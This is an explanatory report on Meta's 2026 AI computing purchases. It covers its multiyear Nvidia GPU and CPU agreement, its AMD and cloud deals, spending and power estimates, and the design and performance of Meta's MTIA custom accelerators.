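# Meta's Chip Suppliers and Its February 2026 Commitment to Nvidia

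## Meta's demand for computing and the chips that meet it

Meta Platforms is the American company that runs Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads. Meta (2026) reported that 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day, and AI models pick the posts and advertisements they see. Meta also builds large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in competition with OpenAI, Google and others. All of this takes a lot of computing equipment. On 17 February 2026, Meta and Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, announced a multiyear agreement under which Meta will deploy millions of Nvidia's processors.

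Within ten weeks of the agreement, Meta signed with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in the same kind of chip, reportedly rented chips from Google, published a plan for four chips of its own, and contracted for Amazon's processors. Meta probably isn't abandoning Nvidia, since it ordered millions of Nvidia's products, but its plan to design its own chips suggests that it doesn't want to rely on Nvidia alone. It uses several suppliers partly because its computing jobs differ enough that the best chip for one can be a poor buy for another, and partly because it needs so much computing.

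### Chips, memory and gigawatts

An ordinary server runs on a central processing unit, or CPU, a general-purpose chip that can carry out any program. Running an AI model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which an accelerator does much faster than a CPU because it performs thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia and AMD sell a programmable kind of accelerator, the graphics processing unit or GPU, which was first made for drawing video games. A custom chip is an accelerator that a company designs for its own workloads, usually with a design partner. Meta's family of custom chips is MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), and Google's is the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit). The designer of a custom chip can save money and power by leaving out whatever the company's software never uses, but that software may change after the design is final. Both kinds of accelerator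 still need CPUs to fetch and prepare the data and run the other software around the model.

Manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside an accelerator's processor because the processor can work only on data that has reached it. The memory's capacity determines how large a model fits on one chip, and its bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read that model. Memory remains a bottleneck whichever company supplies the chips. *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026), a July 2026 Reuters report on an internal Meta memo, described a general shortage of memory chips and a multiyear contract between Meta and Samsung to secure them. Meta had made similar contracts with Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fibre-optic equipment.

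Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using an enormous body of text, images or user behaviour. The model makes a prediction, the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and the cycle repeats. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Unlike a training run, which ends, inference continues for as long as people use the product, and the computing it requires grows with the number of people and how much they ask for.

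Companies measure data-centre capacity in gigawatts (billions of watts) because electric power is often the hardest thing to obtain and limits how many chips a site can hold. The unit also lets a buyer add up capacity across chips from several makers. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can run about 8,300 racks, or 600,000 GPUs, if none of the power goes to cooling. Gigawatts are a crude measure of computing because newer chips usually do more arithmetic per watt, and two sites with the same power supply can differ severalfold in how much work they do.

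### Meta's three kinds of work

Meta's demand for computing began with ranking and recommendation, which still pay for everything else. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the company as "three giant transformers" that run recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and advertising. (A transformer is a neural network design also used in language models.) When someone opens a feed, the system first narrows a vast stock of posts and advertisements to a manageable set. It then scores each candidate by the predicted chance that this person will watch, click or buy, and shows those with the highest scores.

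A recommendation model traditionally makes those predictions by looking up a stored list of numbers for each user, post, page and advertiser involved. The tables holding these lists are huge, but each request reads only a few scattered rows. A chip for this job therefore needs a lot of memory with fast random access, and comparatively little arithmetic capacity. It must also answer in a fraction of a second, trillions of times over. A top-end GPU can do the work, but much of the arithmetic capacity Meta paid for goes unused. Meta also knows the traffic and owns the code, so recommendation was the natural first job for a custom chip, and Meta started MTIA with it.

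Training a large language model has almost the opposite requirements. It takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single accelerator sustaining 2,000 trillion operations a second would need about 95 years. Meta has to split the job across many thousands of accelerators, which must exchange results after every step, so one slow chip or broken link can hold up all the others. Training therefore requires fast arithmetic, a fast network between the chips, and software reliable enough to keep the whole cluster busy for weeks.

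Inference for language models has two phases with different bottlenecks. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes heavy arithmetic and resembles training. It then produces the answer one token at a time, and for every token it must read the model's parameters from memory again. If each parameter is stored in one byte, the same model takes up 100 gigabytes. An accelerator whose HBM delivers 8 terabytes a second, about the speed of a Blackwell GPU, reads that in an eightieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 80 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, those 80 tokens require 16 trillion operations a second, which leaves more than 99 per cent of the arithmetic capacity idle on a chip capable of several thousand trillion. Operators recover much of this capacity by serving many users from each read of the parameters, until the data that the chip must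 hold for every open conversation fills the memory. For generating tokens, a chip with modest arithmetic capacity and plenty of fast memory can be the better buy.

These boundaries have started to blur, which matters for any chip that takes years to design. Meta's recommendation systems used to consist of many small, specialised models. By October 2025, Meta had merged about a hundred of its advertising models into larger ones, it told investors, and it planned to merge two hundred more. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said that a language model now processes every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram. A new advertising system, the Meta Generative Recommender, uses language models to predict the best advertisement for a person, where the older method scored every candidate separately. As recommendation becomes more like language-model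 inference, a custom chip built narrowly around table lookups would fit it less well each year. A programmable GPU carries less of that risk.

Meta does not publish how it divides its computing among these jobs. Zuckerberg said on the July call only that a "substantial amount" goes to training models and that the rest serves a range of products.

### How much Meta is buying

Meta was a large Nvidia customer long before 2026. The research supercomputer it announced in January 2022 started with 6,080 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs. Two years later, Zuckerberg said Meta would have about 350,000 of the A100's successor, the H100, by the end of 2024.

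Meta's spending has since grown much larger. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for Meta are mostly servers, data centres and networks. In October 2025, the company expected to spend $70–72 billion on them that year. It first forecast $115–135 billion for 2026, then raised the range to $125–145 billion. Later revisions raised only the bottom of the range, first to $130 billion in July. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta raised it again, to $135 billion, with its third-quarter results on 21 October 2026.

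Meta's actual spending is still short of the low end of its forecast. Third-quarter capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, below the $41 billion investors had expected, and The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) puts the total for the first nine months at over $85 billion. To meet its forecast, Meta would have to spend roughly $49–59 billion in the last quarter. A great deal of equipment may arrive in those three months, but if it doesn't, the forecast was too high.

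Capital expenditure is also an imperfect measure of how much computing Meta uses. It includes buildings as well as chips, and it excludes most of what Meta pays to rent capacity from cloud companies, which Meta records as operating costs. In July, Li cited growth in that rent as one reason for rising infrastructure costs.

This spending has begun to strain even Meta's finances. Gerut reports free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, of minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, against $10.6 billion a year earlier. Meta has borrowed money and brought in the investment firm BlackRock as a partner for a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso, Texas. It has also planned a share sale, which Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* five days after the results. Even a small difference in chip prices therefore matters to Meta. If servers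 took half of a $140 billion budget, cutting their cost by a tenth would save $7 billion a year.

According to the July memo, as reported by Paul and colleagues, Meta intends to deploy seven gigawatts of computing infrastructure in 2026 and double that number in 2027. This could mean that Meta will add seven gigawatts in 2026 and another fourteen in 2027 to its existing capacity, or that its total capacity will be seven gigawatts in 2026 and fourteen in 2027.

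The figures are almost certainly totals, not additions. The Reuters story opens with a plan to raise "overall computing power to 14 gigawatts", but adding twenty-one gigawatts in two years would take Meta past that total. The headline also says that Meta will double its capacity, which additions of seven and then fourteen gigawatts would do only if Meta had started 2026 with exactly seven. The cost of additions on that scale also makes them unlikely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion. At that price, fourteen new gigawatts in 2027 would cost at least $700 billion, well over half of the $1.2 trillion that, in Gerut's account, analysts expect the whole technology industry to spend that year.

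Even if the figures are totals, adding seven gigawatts in 2027 would cost $350 billion or more at Huang's price, so Meta would need far higher spending, cheaper chips, or money and buildings supplied by others. Meta has not confirmed the plan. It declined to comment to Reuters, and when an analyst asked about doubling capacity on the July call, Li gave no gigawatt figure or 2027 spending forecast. Li said Meta wants as much capacity as it can get in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and after, it is preparing sites and networks now and will choose servers later. A good part of Meta's future chip purchases may therefore still be undecided, and Li said the custom chips help give Meta "supply chain leverage".

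Greater efficiency could leave Meta needing less computing than it has planned for, though growth in users could offset the savings. Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Meta plans to make Muse, its personal AI agent, ten times more efficient in its use of computing within a year, according to *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). But Muse had only about 10 million users in the United States and Canada then. Meta's apps reach 360 times as many people every day, so a tenfold gain in efficiency would do little to limit demand if even a fair share of them started using Muse.

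### An advertising company with computing to sell

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also buy accelerators in very large numbers, but they rent much of their capacity to other businesses. They have to stock chips that their customers know how to program, and the rent helps pay for those chips. Meta has mostly used its capacity itself. In the second quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion in revenue, nearly 98 per cent, and Meta reported no separate line for cloud computing. It can choose a chip that nobody else could use, so long as its own engineers can make it work, but it has to earn the money back through advertisements and its own products.

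That began to change in the summer of 2026. On 1 July, *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Meta was building a cloud business to sell excess capacity. Later that month, the New York Times reported that Meta was in talks to lease capacity to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic* (Milwaukee Sun) puts the value at up to $10 billion over two years, and *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) describes the talks as early. No signed lease appears to have followed. Meta sells outside developers access to its Muse Spark model, so it already runs some inference for paying customers, but renting out the machines themselves was still a possibility on the July call. Zuckerberg said that Meta had received many offers for its computing at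 well above what it had paid, but that selling "intelligence" built on the chips would earn a higher margin, and that it would be foolish to sell all of the capacity for a short-term profit.

An analyst asked on the same call why Meta was buying capacity from other companies while it was receiving offers for its own. Zuckerberg answered that there is nowhere near enough computing to meet all the demand. This shortage also partly explains the purchases of early 2026, since a buyer that cannot get enough from any one source has reason to sign with several, whatever it thinks of their chips. Leasing out capacity would give Meta another reason to favour Nvidia. An outside tenant brings its own software, and many cloud companies offer Nvidia's GPUs, whereas MTIA runs only Meta's workloads. Others could use the GPUs that Meta no longer needs, which makes a very large order less risky.

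## What Meta and Nvidia agreed in February 2026

Nvidia and Meta each published a statement about their agreement on 17 February 2026, but neither published the contract. The trade site TechInformed quotes Nvidia as saying the partnership would support "the large-scale deployment" of its CPUs and networking equipment and of "millions of NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin GPUs". The "millions" in the headlines came from Nvidia. Meta's statement described a "large-scale deployment of NVIDIA technology" and gave no number of chips.

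### The announcement, item by item

In February, Nvidia was selling Blackwell GPUs, and their successor, Rubin, was due later in the year. "Millions" covers both generations together, so two million GPUs in any mix would satisfy it. Press reports made the agreement sound firmer and more exact than that. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia lands massive Meta deal and pushes into CPU market*, Meta "has committed to purchasing" millions of chips. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) leaves out Blackwell and adds "a similar number" of CPUs, though neither company gave a number for those. Reuters' *Nvidia to sell Meta millions of chips in multiyear deal* (2026) describes a signed deal, but a signed deal can still leave the buyer some freedom over how many chips it takes.

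Nvidia also named its GB300 systems, which combine the latest Blackwell GPUs with Grace CPUs. A rack usually holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. These systems were already on sale, so Meta could act on this part of the agreement immediately.

According to Nvidia, Meta will install Grace CPUs in servers without GPUs, and is the first company to do so on a large scale. For Vera, the CPU that follows Grace, Nvidia said only that the two companies are working together and that there is "potential for large-scale deployment in 2027". SiliconANGLE and The Decoder both reported the 2027 deployment as a plan.

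The networking part of the agreement was only partly new. Meta said it had adopted Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet equipment for linking accelerators, across its infrastructure. According to TechInformed, Nvidia had announced in an earlier release that Meta would build Spectrum switches into FBOSS, the system that runs Meta's own network switches.

The agreement also covers confidential computing for WhatsApp. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the phones at either end can read them. An AI feature that summarises a chat conflicts with this, because its model runs in a data centre and needs the unencrypted text. With confidential computing, the processor handles the text inside a protected area that the server's operator cannot look into, and encrypts whatever leaves it. The processor can also sign a record of the software it is running, which a phone can check before sending anything.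 Meta had already described its version, Private Processing, in technical papers. It listed confidential computing, like Spectrum-X, among the things it "has also adopted". SiliconANGLE reported that the security products also cover Facebook and Instagram, but Meta named only WhatsApp.

Meta will use one architecture across its own data centres and those of Nvidia's cloud partners, companies such as CoreWeave that buy Nvidia's systems and rent them out. Engineers can then move a model from owned machines to rented ones with little rework. The agreement's total of millions of GPUs is harder to interpret because it may include rented ones. If it does, cloud companies will have paid Nvidia for those GPUs, and Meta may never own them.

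### What the companies left out

The companies did not disclose the price, the split between Blackwell and Rubin, or the delivery dates. They called the agreement "multiyear" without saying how many years. Nvidia did not say how many of the systems would go to Meta's own sites and how many to cloud partners. Neither company said whether Meta has to pay if it takes fewer chips than planned, or whether Nvidia owes anything if it delivers late.

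Nvidia and Meta also didn't say whether the deal was exclusive, but Meta's next purchase strongly suggests it wasn't. On 24 February, a week later, Meta agreed to deploy six gigawatts of equipment built on AMD's processors. AMD disclosed much more about the terms. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) gives a start in the second half of 2026, a span of five years and a value of "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, in the words of AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. That implies a total of at least $60 billion. Nvidia and Meta could have disclosed as much without revealing what Meta pays for a chip.

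The analyst Patrick Moorhead, whom Reuters cites, thought Nvidia probably publicised the deal to show that it had kept a large business with Meta and was gaining ground in CPUs. This seems plausible, since Meta was then in talks with Google to use Google's TPUs. A large round number would be enough to show this, and a delivery schedule would only have given investors targets to hold Nvidia to.

### What the agreement may be worth

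Ben Bajarin, who heads the consultancy Creative Strategies, gave the best-known estimate of the deal's value. AIBars' *Silicon Giants Unite*, an unsigned article, quotes him as saying that the deal is "certainly in the tens of billions of dollars" and that a good portion of Meta's capital expenditure would go towards it. The Decoder reports his estimate as "billions" and attributes "tens of billions" to The Register, a technology news site. Neither article explains how Bajarin or The Register arrived at their figures.

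AIBars suggests that the total could reach $50 billion, because a million GPUs at $3.5 million per rack would cost about $48 billion. The arithmetic is correct, since a million GPUs fill about 13,900 racks, but the estimate assumes only one million GPUs rather than "millions". At the same price, two million GPUs would cost about $97 billion, and three million about $146 billion, slightly more than the top of Meta's forecast for its total capital expenditure in 2026.

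If the rack price is even roughly right, "tens of billions" fits only if the true figure is near the top of that range or Meta's own firm purchases cover only some of the millions of GPUs. Cloud partners might buy some, or Meta might have firm orders for the first deliveries and only a plan for the rest. A large discount would also bring the total closer to that range, though Nvidia had little reason to offer one during a shortage.

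Investors took the agreement as good news for Meta and Nvidia and bad news for AMD. ChatAI's *Meta to Deploy Millions of Nvidia Chips in Expanded AI Deal* reports that Meta's and Nvidia's shares rose in extended trading, while AMD's fell about 4 per cent. The financial site Fintool put AMD's after-hours fall at 2.5 per cent, perhaps because it took the price at a different time. Fintool also inferred that AMD would get only a limited share of Meta's additional spending, which seemed reasonable at the time but no longer did a week later.

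Srini Pajjuri of RBC Capital Markets, quoted by Fintool, called the deal "clearly incremental for NVIDIA", meaning that it adds to the sales Nvidia could already expect. That is easy to accept for CPUs, because Meta had not bought Nvidia's on their own at this scale before. It is harder to assess for GPUs, because Meta was already one of Nvidia's biggest customers and would surely have bought a great many Blackwell and Rubin GPUs without an announcement. Pajjuri also expected AMD and Intel to lose a modest amount of server CPU sales to Meta.

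### How much power the GPUs would need

The size of the order is easier to judge in gigawatts. A 72-GPU Blackwell rack draws 120 kilowatts, including its CPUs and internal switches, so a million GPUs need 1.67 gigawatts. A data centre also uses power for cooling and for storage and network equipment outside the racks, and loses some in converting the supply. Allowing an extra fifth for this gives two gigawatts per million GPUs.

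ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026) describes a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. A GB300 rack has the same number of GPUs and CPUs, but the Rubin rack needs more power because each Rubin GPU draws more than a Blackwell GPU. The last column below uses an assumed 200 kilowatts per rack and the same extra fifth.

| GPUs | Racks | If all are Blackwell | If all are Rubin |
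|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13,900 | 2.0 GW | 3.3 GW |
| 2 million | 27,800 | 4.0 GW | 6.7 GW |
| 3 million | 41,700 | 6.0 GW | 10.0 GW |

These figures assume that every GPU sits in a 72-GPU rack and that Meta sets aside enough power to run all of them at full load. They also depend on what Nvidia counts as a GPU. Each Blackwell or Rubin package holds two large processor dies. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that it would count each die as a GPU, and it called the coming Rubin rack NVL144. It later went back to counting packages, and the same rack is now the NVL72. The table counts packages, so if Nvidia's "millions" were dies, every power figure would halve.

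The least demanding reading of "millions" is two million Blackwell GPUs. These would need four times the power of Prometheus, Meta's one-gigawatt site in Ohio, and would use most of the capacity of Hyperion, the Louisiana site that Meta plans to build up to five gigawatts. Three million Rubin GPUs would need more power than the combined capacity of Prometheus, Hyperion and the one-gigawatt El Paso data centre.

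Meta reportedly plans to go from seven gigawatts in 2026 to fourteen in 2027, and two million Rubin GPUs would take 6.7 of the seven gigawatts added. That would leave almost no room for AMD's processors or Meta's own chips, unless the new equipment replaced older machines. Meta is therefore unlikely to install millions of Rubin GPUs in its own buildings by the end of 2027. The "millions" are more plausible if a large share are Blackwells, if cloud partners house many of them, or if deliveries continue after 2027.

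### How binding the agreement is

If Meta had to buy millions of GPUs even if its plans changed, the obligation should appear among the non-cancelable contractual commitments it reports each quarter. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to Meta's first-quarter accounts, lists a total of $237.67 billion on 31 March. This covers rented cloud capacity, servers, network equipment, data centres and consumer devices. Meta does not break the total down by supplier or name Nvidia alongside it.

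The change in the total is more informative. Belcourt, an automated summary of Meta's results, puts the increase during the first quarter at $107 billion and attributes it to multiyear cloud deals and infrastructure agreements. Two million GPUs at $3.5 million a rack would account for $97 billion of that, leaving $10 billion for AMD, the cloud companies and everyone else who signed with Meta in those three months, which is hard to believe. Meta probably did not take on a firm obligation in February for everything Nvidia announced. Some of the GPUs could have been on order before January, and cloud partners may be buying others.

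The due dates also suggest that Meta makes many of its firm commitments late. At the end of March, $42.25 billion of the total was due during the rest of 2026, when Meta still expected to make more than $100 billion in capital expenditure. By the end of June, the amount due in the rest of the year had grown to $53.52 billion, even though the period was three months shorter, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*, an article on the second-quarter filing. Meta must have signed at least $11 billion of new obligations from April to June that were due before the end of the year. This pattern would appear if a company agreed broad terms with a supplier first and placed firm orders a few months before delivery. But the totals include other kinds of purchase, so they don't establish that the Nvidia agreement works this way.

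Meta's commitments as a whole run for a long time. They totaled $349.31 billion by 30 June, a figure BTW Media also reports, with $81.65 billion due in 2027 and about $214 billion due in 2028 or later. Much of the later amount is probably rent for cloud capacity, which companies usually contract for over several years. If the cloud company supplies Nvidia's GPUs, such a contract ties Meta to Nvidia's chips for years, even though Meta didn't order them from Nvidia itself.

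Meta's March accounts include $5 billion in cash that it cannot use for other purposes until it has met its obligations under "a multi-year purchase agreement". The seller evidently wanted security that Meta would go through with its purchases. Meta has not named the seller, which may be a chip supplier. It could be Nvidia, but it could as easily be AMD or a maker of memory chips.

Susan Li said in July that Meta would put off choosing its servers for 2028 and beyond. "Generally, we believe near term capacity is more valuable than long term capacity," she said on the company's second-quarter call. Her remark also suggests that Meta has some freedom, because she could hardly have described those decisions as open if the February agreement had already fixed most of its server purchases for 2028.

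Meta does have a server agreement for those years, since its deal with AMD is meant to last five years from late 2026. Li's remark may have referred to capacity beyond what Meta had already arranged, or Li may have regarded even the long agreements as adjustable. Either way, the Nvidia agreement probably consists of firm orders for the near term and a shared plan for later years, with Meta keeping some control over how much of the plan it carries out. In a shortage this would suit both companies, because Nvidia could plan its production around a large customer and Meta could expect a share of the supply.

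### What Nvidia had delivered by December 2026

By early December, neither company had published how many chips had been delivered under the agreement. Belcourt's summary of Meta's first-quarter results mentions new Nvidia systems but doesn't give a quantity. Meta had early access to the Vera CPU. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with hyperscalers, told Reuters in February that Meta had already tried some of its workloads on it and that the results looked "very promising".

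Vera Rubin racks, which combine the new CPU with Rubin GPUs, began to reach customers in the summer. In June, *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported deliveries to large cloud companies. In July, *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (郑, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, listed CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle as running the racks. Nvidia had added Nebius by the time of its November results, which TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* covers, but neither list includes Meta.

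Meta's absence from that list means little, because every company named on it sells computing to others and Meta mostly does not. CoreWeave and Nebius both rent capacity to Meta, so Meta may already have been using some of those racks. Its absence from two other lists in Zheng's article is harder to explain. Nvidia named OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX among the customers that received Vera CPUs in June, and CoreWeave, Microsoft, SpaceX and Tesla as the first to adopt its newest Spectrum switches. Several of these companies buy for their own use, as Meta does. Still, Nvidia did not present the CPU list as complete, and it had never promised Meta large numbers of Vera CPUs before 2027.

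Nvidia's production volume is better evidence of how much Meta can have received. In August Nvidia expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in its third quarter, which ended in October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* puts that at a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. At $3.5 million a rack, it amounts to about 5,700 racks, or 410,000 GPUs, for all of Nvidia's customers, and fewer if a rack costs more. Supermicro, one of the companies that build the racks, announced its first shipments only in late September. Almost all the Nvidia GPUs that Meta installed in 2026 were therefore probably Blackwells, and in December most of any large Rubin order had still not been delivered.

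## How Meta's own accelerators work and which jobs they do

The first two generations of Meta's MTIA chips run trained recommendation models, and the MTIA 300 trains new ones. Meta's next three chips, due by the end of 2027, are meant mostly for language models. Meta designs them with Broadcom, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them. *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), Meta's technical roadmap of 11 March, covers the whole family. Meta's engineers have presented papers on the first three generations at ISCA, a leading academic conference on computer architecture.

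### Processing elements and memory

*Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of an MTIA chip. It describes the MTIA 2i, which Meta now calls the MTIA 200. The chip has 64 processing elements in an eight-by-eight grid. Each element is a small computer with two general-purpose cores and several circuits that each do one type of operation very fast.

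The cores issue the instructions for multiplying two tables of numbers, and a transfer unit loads blocks of both tables into the element's own memory. One circuit multiplies the blocks, holding one in place while streaming the other past it. A second circuit adds up the partial results and can pass them to a neighbouring element if the sum is split across several. A third applies the next function in the model. These units work on different blocks at the same time, so the multipliers spend less time idle.

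Supplying the grid with data is harder. Each element can read its 384 kilobytes of local memory at 1 terabyte a second. All 64 share 256 megabytes of SRAM, fast memory on the chip, which they can read at 2.7 terabytes a second. The rest of the data is stored in 64 to 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, the cheap, low-power memory used in phones, which runs at only 0.2 terabytes a second. Meta left out HBM because of its cost and relied on SRAM to handle most of the memory accesses in recommendation models.

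The choice of memory has also affected the models. Engineers working on one of Meta's top five recommendation models wanted to triple one set of inputs, but the intermediate results no longer fitted in SRAM, and throughput fell by 90 per cent. They rejected the change and added two small layers instead, which improved the predictions about as much.

Starting with the MTIA 300, Meta uses HBM and builds each chip from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon in one package. The MTIA 300 has one chiplet for computing and two for networking. The MTIA 400 has two for computing, each with 48 processing elements and a spare row, according to ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on an August chip conference. The MTIA 500 will have four smaller compute chiplets. Meta can upgrade one kind of chiplet without redesigning the rest, and it wants to ship a new chip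 about every six months. A chip often reaches production two years after its designers guessed what models would need, and more frequent releases give them more chances to correct the guess.

The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also share a chassis, a rack and a network, so Meta can install a newer chip where an older one would have gone. A rack system holds 72 chips. Its cooling equipment can circulate liquid past the chips and release the heat into the air, which lets Meta use the system in older data centres that have no liquid supply.

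A site with the right racks for the MTIA 500 could still have too little power to fill them. SiliconANGLE's (2026) coverage of the roadmap puts the chip at 1,700 watts, twenty times the MTIA 200's maximum of 85. Without counting any CPUs or switches, seventy-two of them would draw 122 kilowatts, about as much as a whole Blackwell rack.

### How the MTIA 200 compared with GPUs

Meta tested the MTIA 200 against GPUs on live traffic. Its software prepared a version of one trained model for each chip and split users' requests between MTIA and GPU servers in the same data-centre regions. Engineers compared response times, error rates, prediction accuracy and advertising revenue, since worse ad selection could cancel out the savings from a cheaper chip. They measured cost as total cost of ownership, which includes both buying and running a machine.

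Across the models that Meta had launched on the MTIA 200, the cost was on average 44 per cent lower than on GPUs. For nine production models that Coburn and colleagues report separately, the MTIA 200 did 1.33 to 2.1 times as much work per dollar as the GPUs and 0.8 to 1.21 times as much per watt, with a per-watt average of 0.99. The chip therefore saved Meta money but hardly any power, which is often what limits a data centre. Some of the cost saving may be the profit that a GPU seller would have earned. After six months of use, Meta found that it could reserve nearly 40 per cent less power for each MTIA rack, but only because its original estimate had been cautious.

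The average covers only models that Meta chose to move to the chip, and Meta could leave poorly suited models on GPUs. The gains also required tuning. One model that earns a large share of Meta's advertising revenue at first did half as much work per dollar on the MTIA 200 as on GPUs. Over eight months, engineers raised that to 1.8 times the GPU figure, even as the model grew to need almost seven times as much arithmetic per prediction. Meta can justify this effort for its biggest models, but it has many smaller ones that nobody has time to tune by hand.

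The MTIA 200's small size turned out to be an advantage because Meta can assign computing capacity in smaller pieces. Meta keeps spare capacity for busy hours, and a large GPU serving a small model sits partly idle the rest of the time. A server with 24 MTIA 200s does about as much work as one with eight GPUs. In production, the chip's efficiency was 5 to 90 per cent better than in tests that replayed recorded traffic.

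Meta could also repair its own chip faster than its GPUs. In 2024, a stress test made about 1 per cent of the servers lose contact with an MTIA 200, because the chip and the server could each end up waiting for the other. Meta fixed this with new firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. It released 23 firmware updates for the MTIA 200 that year, but could deploy only one or two a year for its GPUs.

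### The four chips on the roadmap

The computing rates below are in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations a second. A chip that uses fewer bits for each number moves less data and does more operations a second, but with less precision. Meta uses the MX8 and MX4 formats, which store each number in 8 or 4 bits and give every block of numbers a shared scale so that very large and very small values still fit.

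| Chip | Intended job | Memory bandwidth | Peak computing rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | 6.2 TB/s | 1.2 petaflops (8-bit) | In production by March 2026 |
| MTIA 400 | Language models and recommendation | 9.4 TB/s | 12 petaflops (4-bit) | Lab tests finished by March 2026, deployment to follow |
| MTIA 450 | Language-model inference | 19 TB/s | 21 petaflops (4-bit) | First half of 2027 |
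| MTIA 500 | Language-model inference | 28 TB/s | 30 petaflops (4-bit) | End of 2027 |

ServeTheHome gives the MTIA 400's figures, and SiliconANGLE gives the MTIA 300's computing rate. The other figures follow from the percentage gains in Meta's roadmap. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice-president of engineering, gave the dates for the last two chips in September, as reported in 杨's *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

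Meta advertises a 25-fold rise in computing rate from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500, but this compares 8-bit arithmetic on the MTIA 300 with 4-bit arithmetic on the MTIA 500. The MTIA 500 does 10 petaflops at 8 bits, according to SiliconANGLE, about eight times the MTIA 300's rate. The change of format accounts for the remaining factor of three. The 4.5-fold rise in memory bandwidth does not depend on the arithmetic format.

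The balance between computing and memory also changes between generations. From the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 400, Meta raised the 8-bit computing rate fivefold but memory bandwidth by only 50%, because language models need far more arithmetic than recommendation models do. From the MTIA 400 to the MTIA 500, bandwidth triples while the 4-bit computing rate rises by a factor of 2.5.

### How the MTIA 300 moves data between chips

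Lookup tables can hold more than 99 per cent of a recommendation model's parameters, as Meta (2026) explained in an August engineering post about the MTIA 300. The tables are too large for one accelerator, so Meta spreads them over many. The rest of the model is small enough for every accelerator to keep a full copy.

This arrangement makes each training step depend on the network. Each accelerator works on its own batch of examples, but most of the table rows it needs are on other accelerators, so they all begin by sending rows to one another. Each then calculates adjustments to the parameters and sends those for table rows back to the accelerators that hold the rows. The accelerators must also average their adjustments to the part of the model that they all copy, so that the copies stay identical.

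On a GPU, the programs for these exchanges run on the same cores as the training arithmetic. Meta says the arithmetic can slow by more than 20 per cent when both run at once. The MTIA 300 has 72 processing elements for the arithmetic and 16 separate message engines for communication. Each message engine contains a small processor, a connection to the network ports, and, beside the memory, a circuit that copies and adds numbers. The server's CPU lists all the transfers and sums in an exchange in advance, and the message engines then carry them out on their own.

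*HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the software that controls these engines, reports tests in which a large multiplication lost only about 0.5 per cent of its speed while the chip was also communicating. Bland and colleagues think the loss comes from the network ports and the processing elements reading the same HBM.

The MTIA 300's network ports are inside the chip package, on the two network chiplets. In most GPU servers, the ports are on a separate card, and data has to cross another connection to reach it. The chip has twelve ports of 100 gigabytes a second each, and Meta can connect any of them to the other 15 accelerators in the rack or to other racks. Meta gives most of the bandwidth to traffic within the rack and 200 gigabytes a second to traffic between racks.

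The software partly offsets that imbalance by sending data between racks once and then sharing it within each rack. With 128 accelerators in eight racks, one common type of exchange ran at 838 gigabytes a second, more than four times what the links between racks could carry alone.

Small racks suit this work because the jobs are small compared with those for language models. Three-quarters of Meta's production training jobs for recommendation models use 64 GPUs or fewer, and 99 per cent use 128 or fewer, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), a paper on training at Meta. Sixty-four accelerators would fill four MTIA 300 racks.

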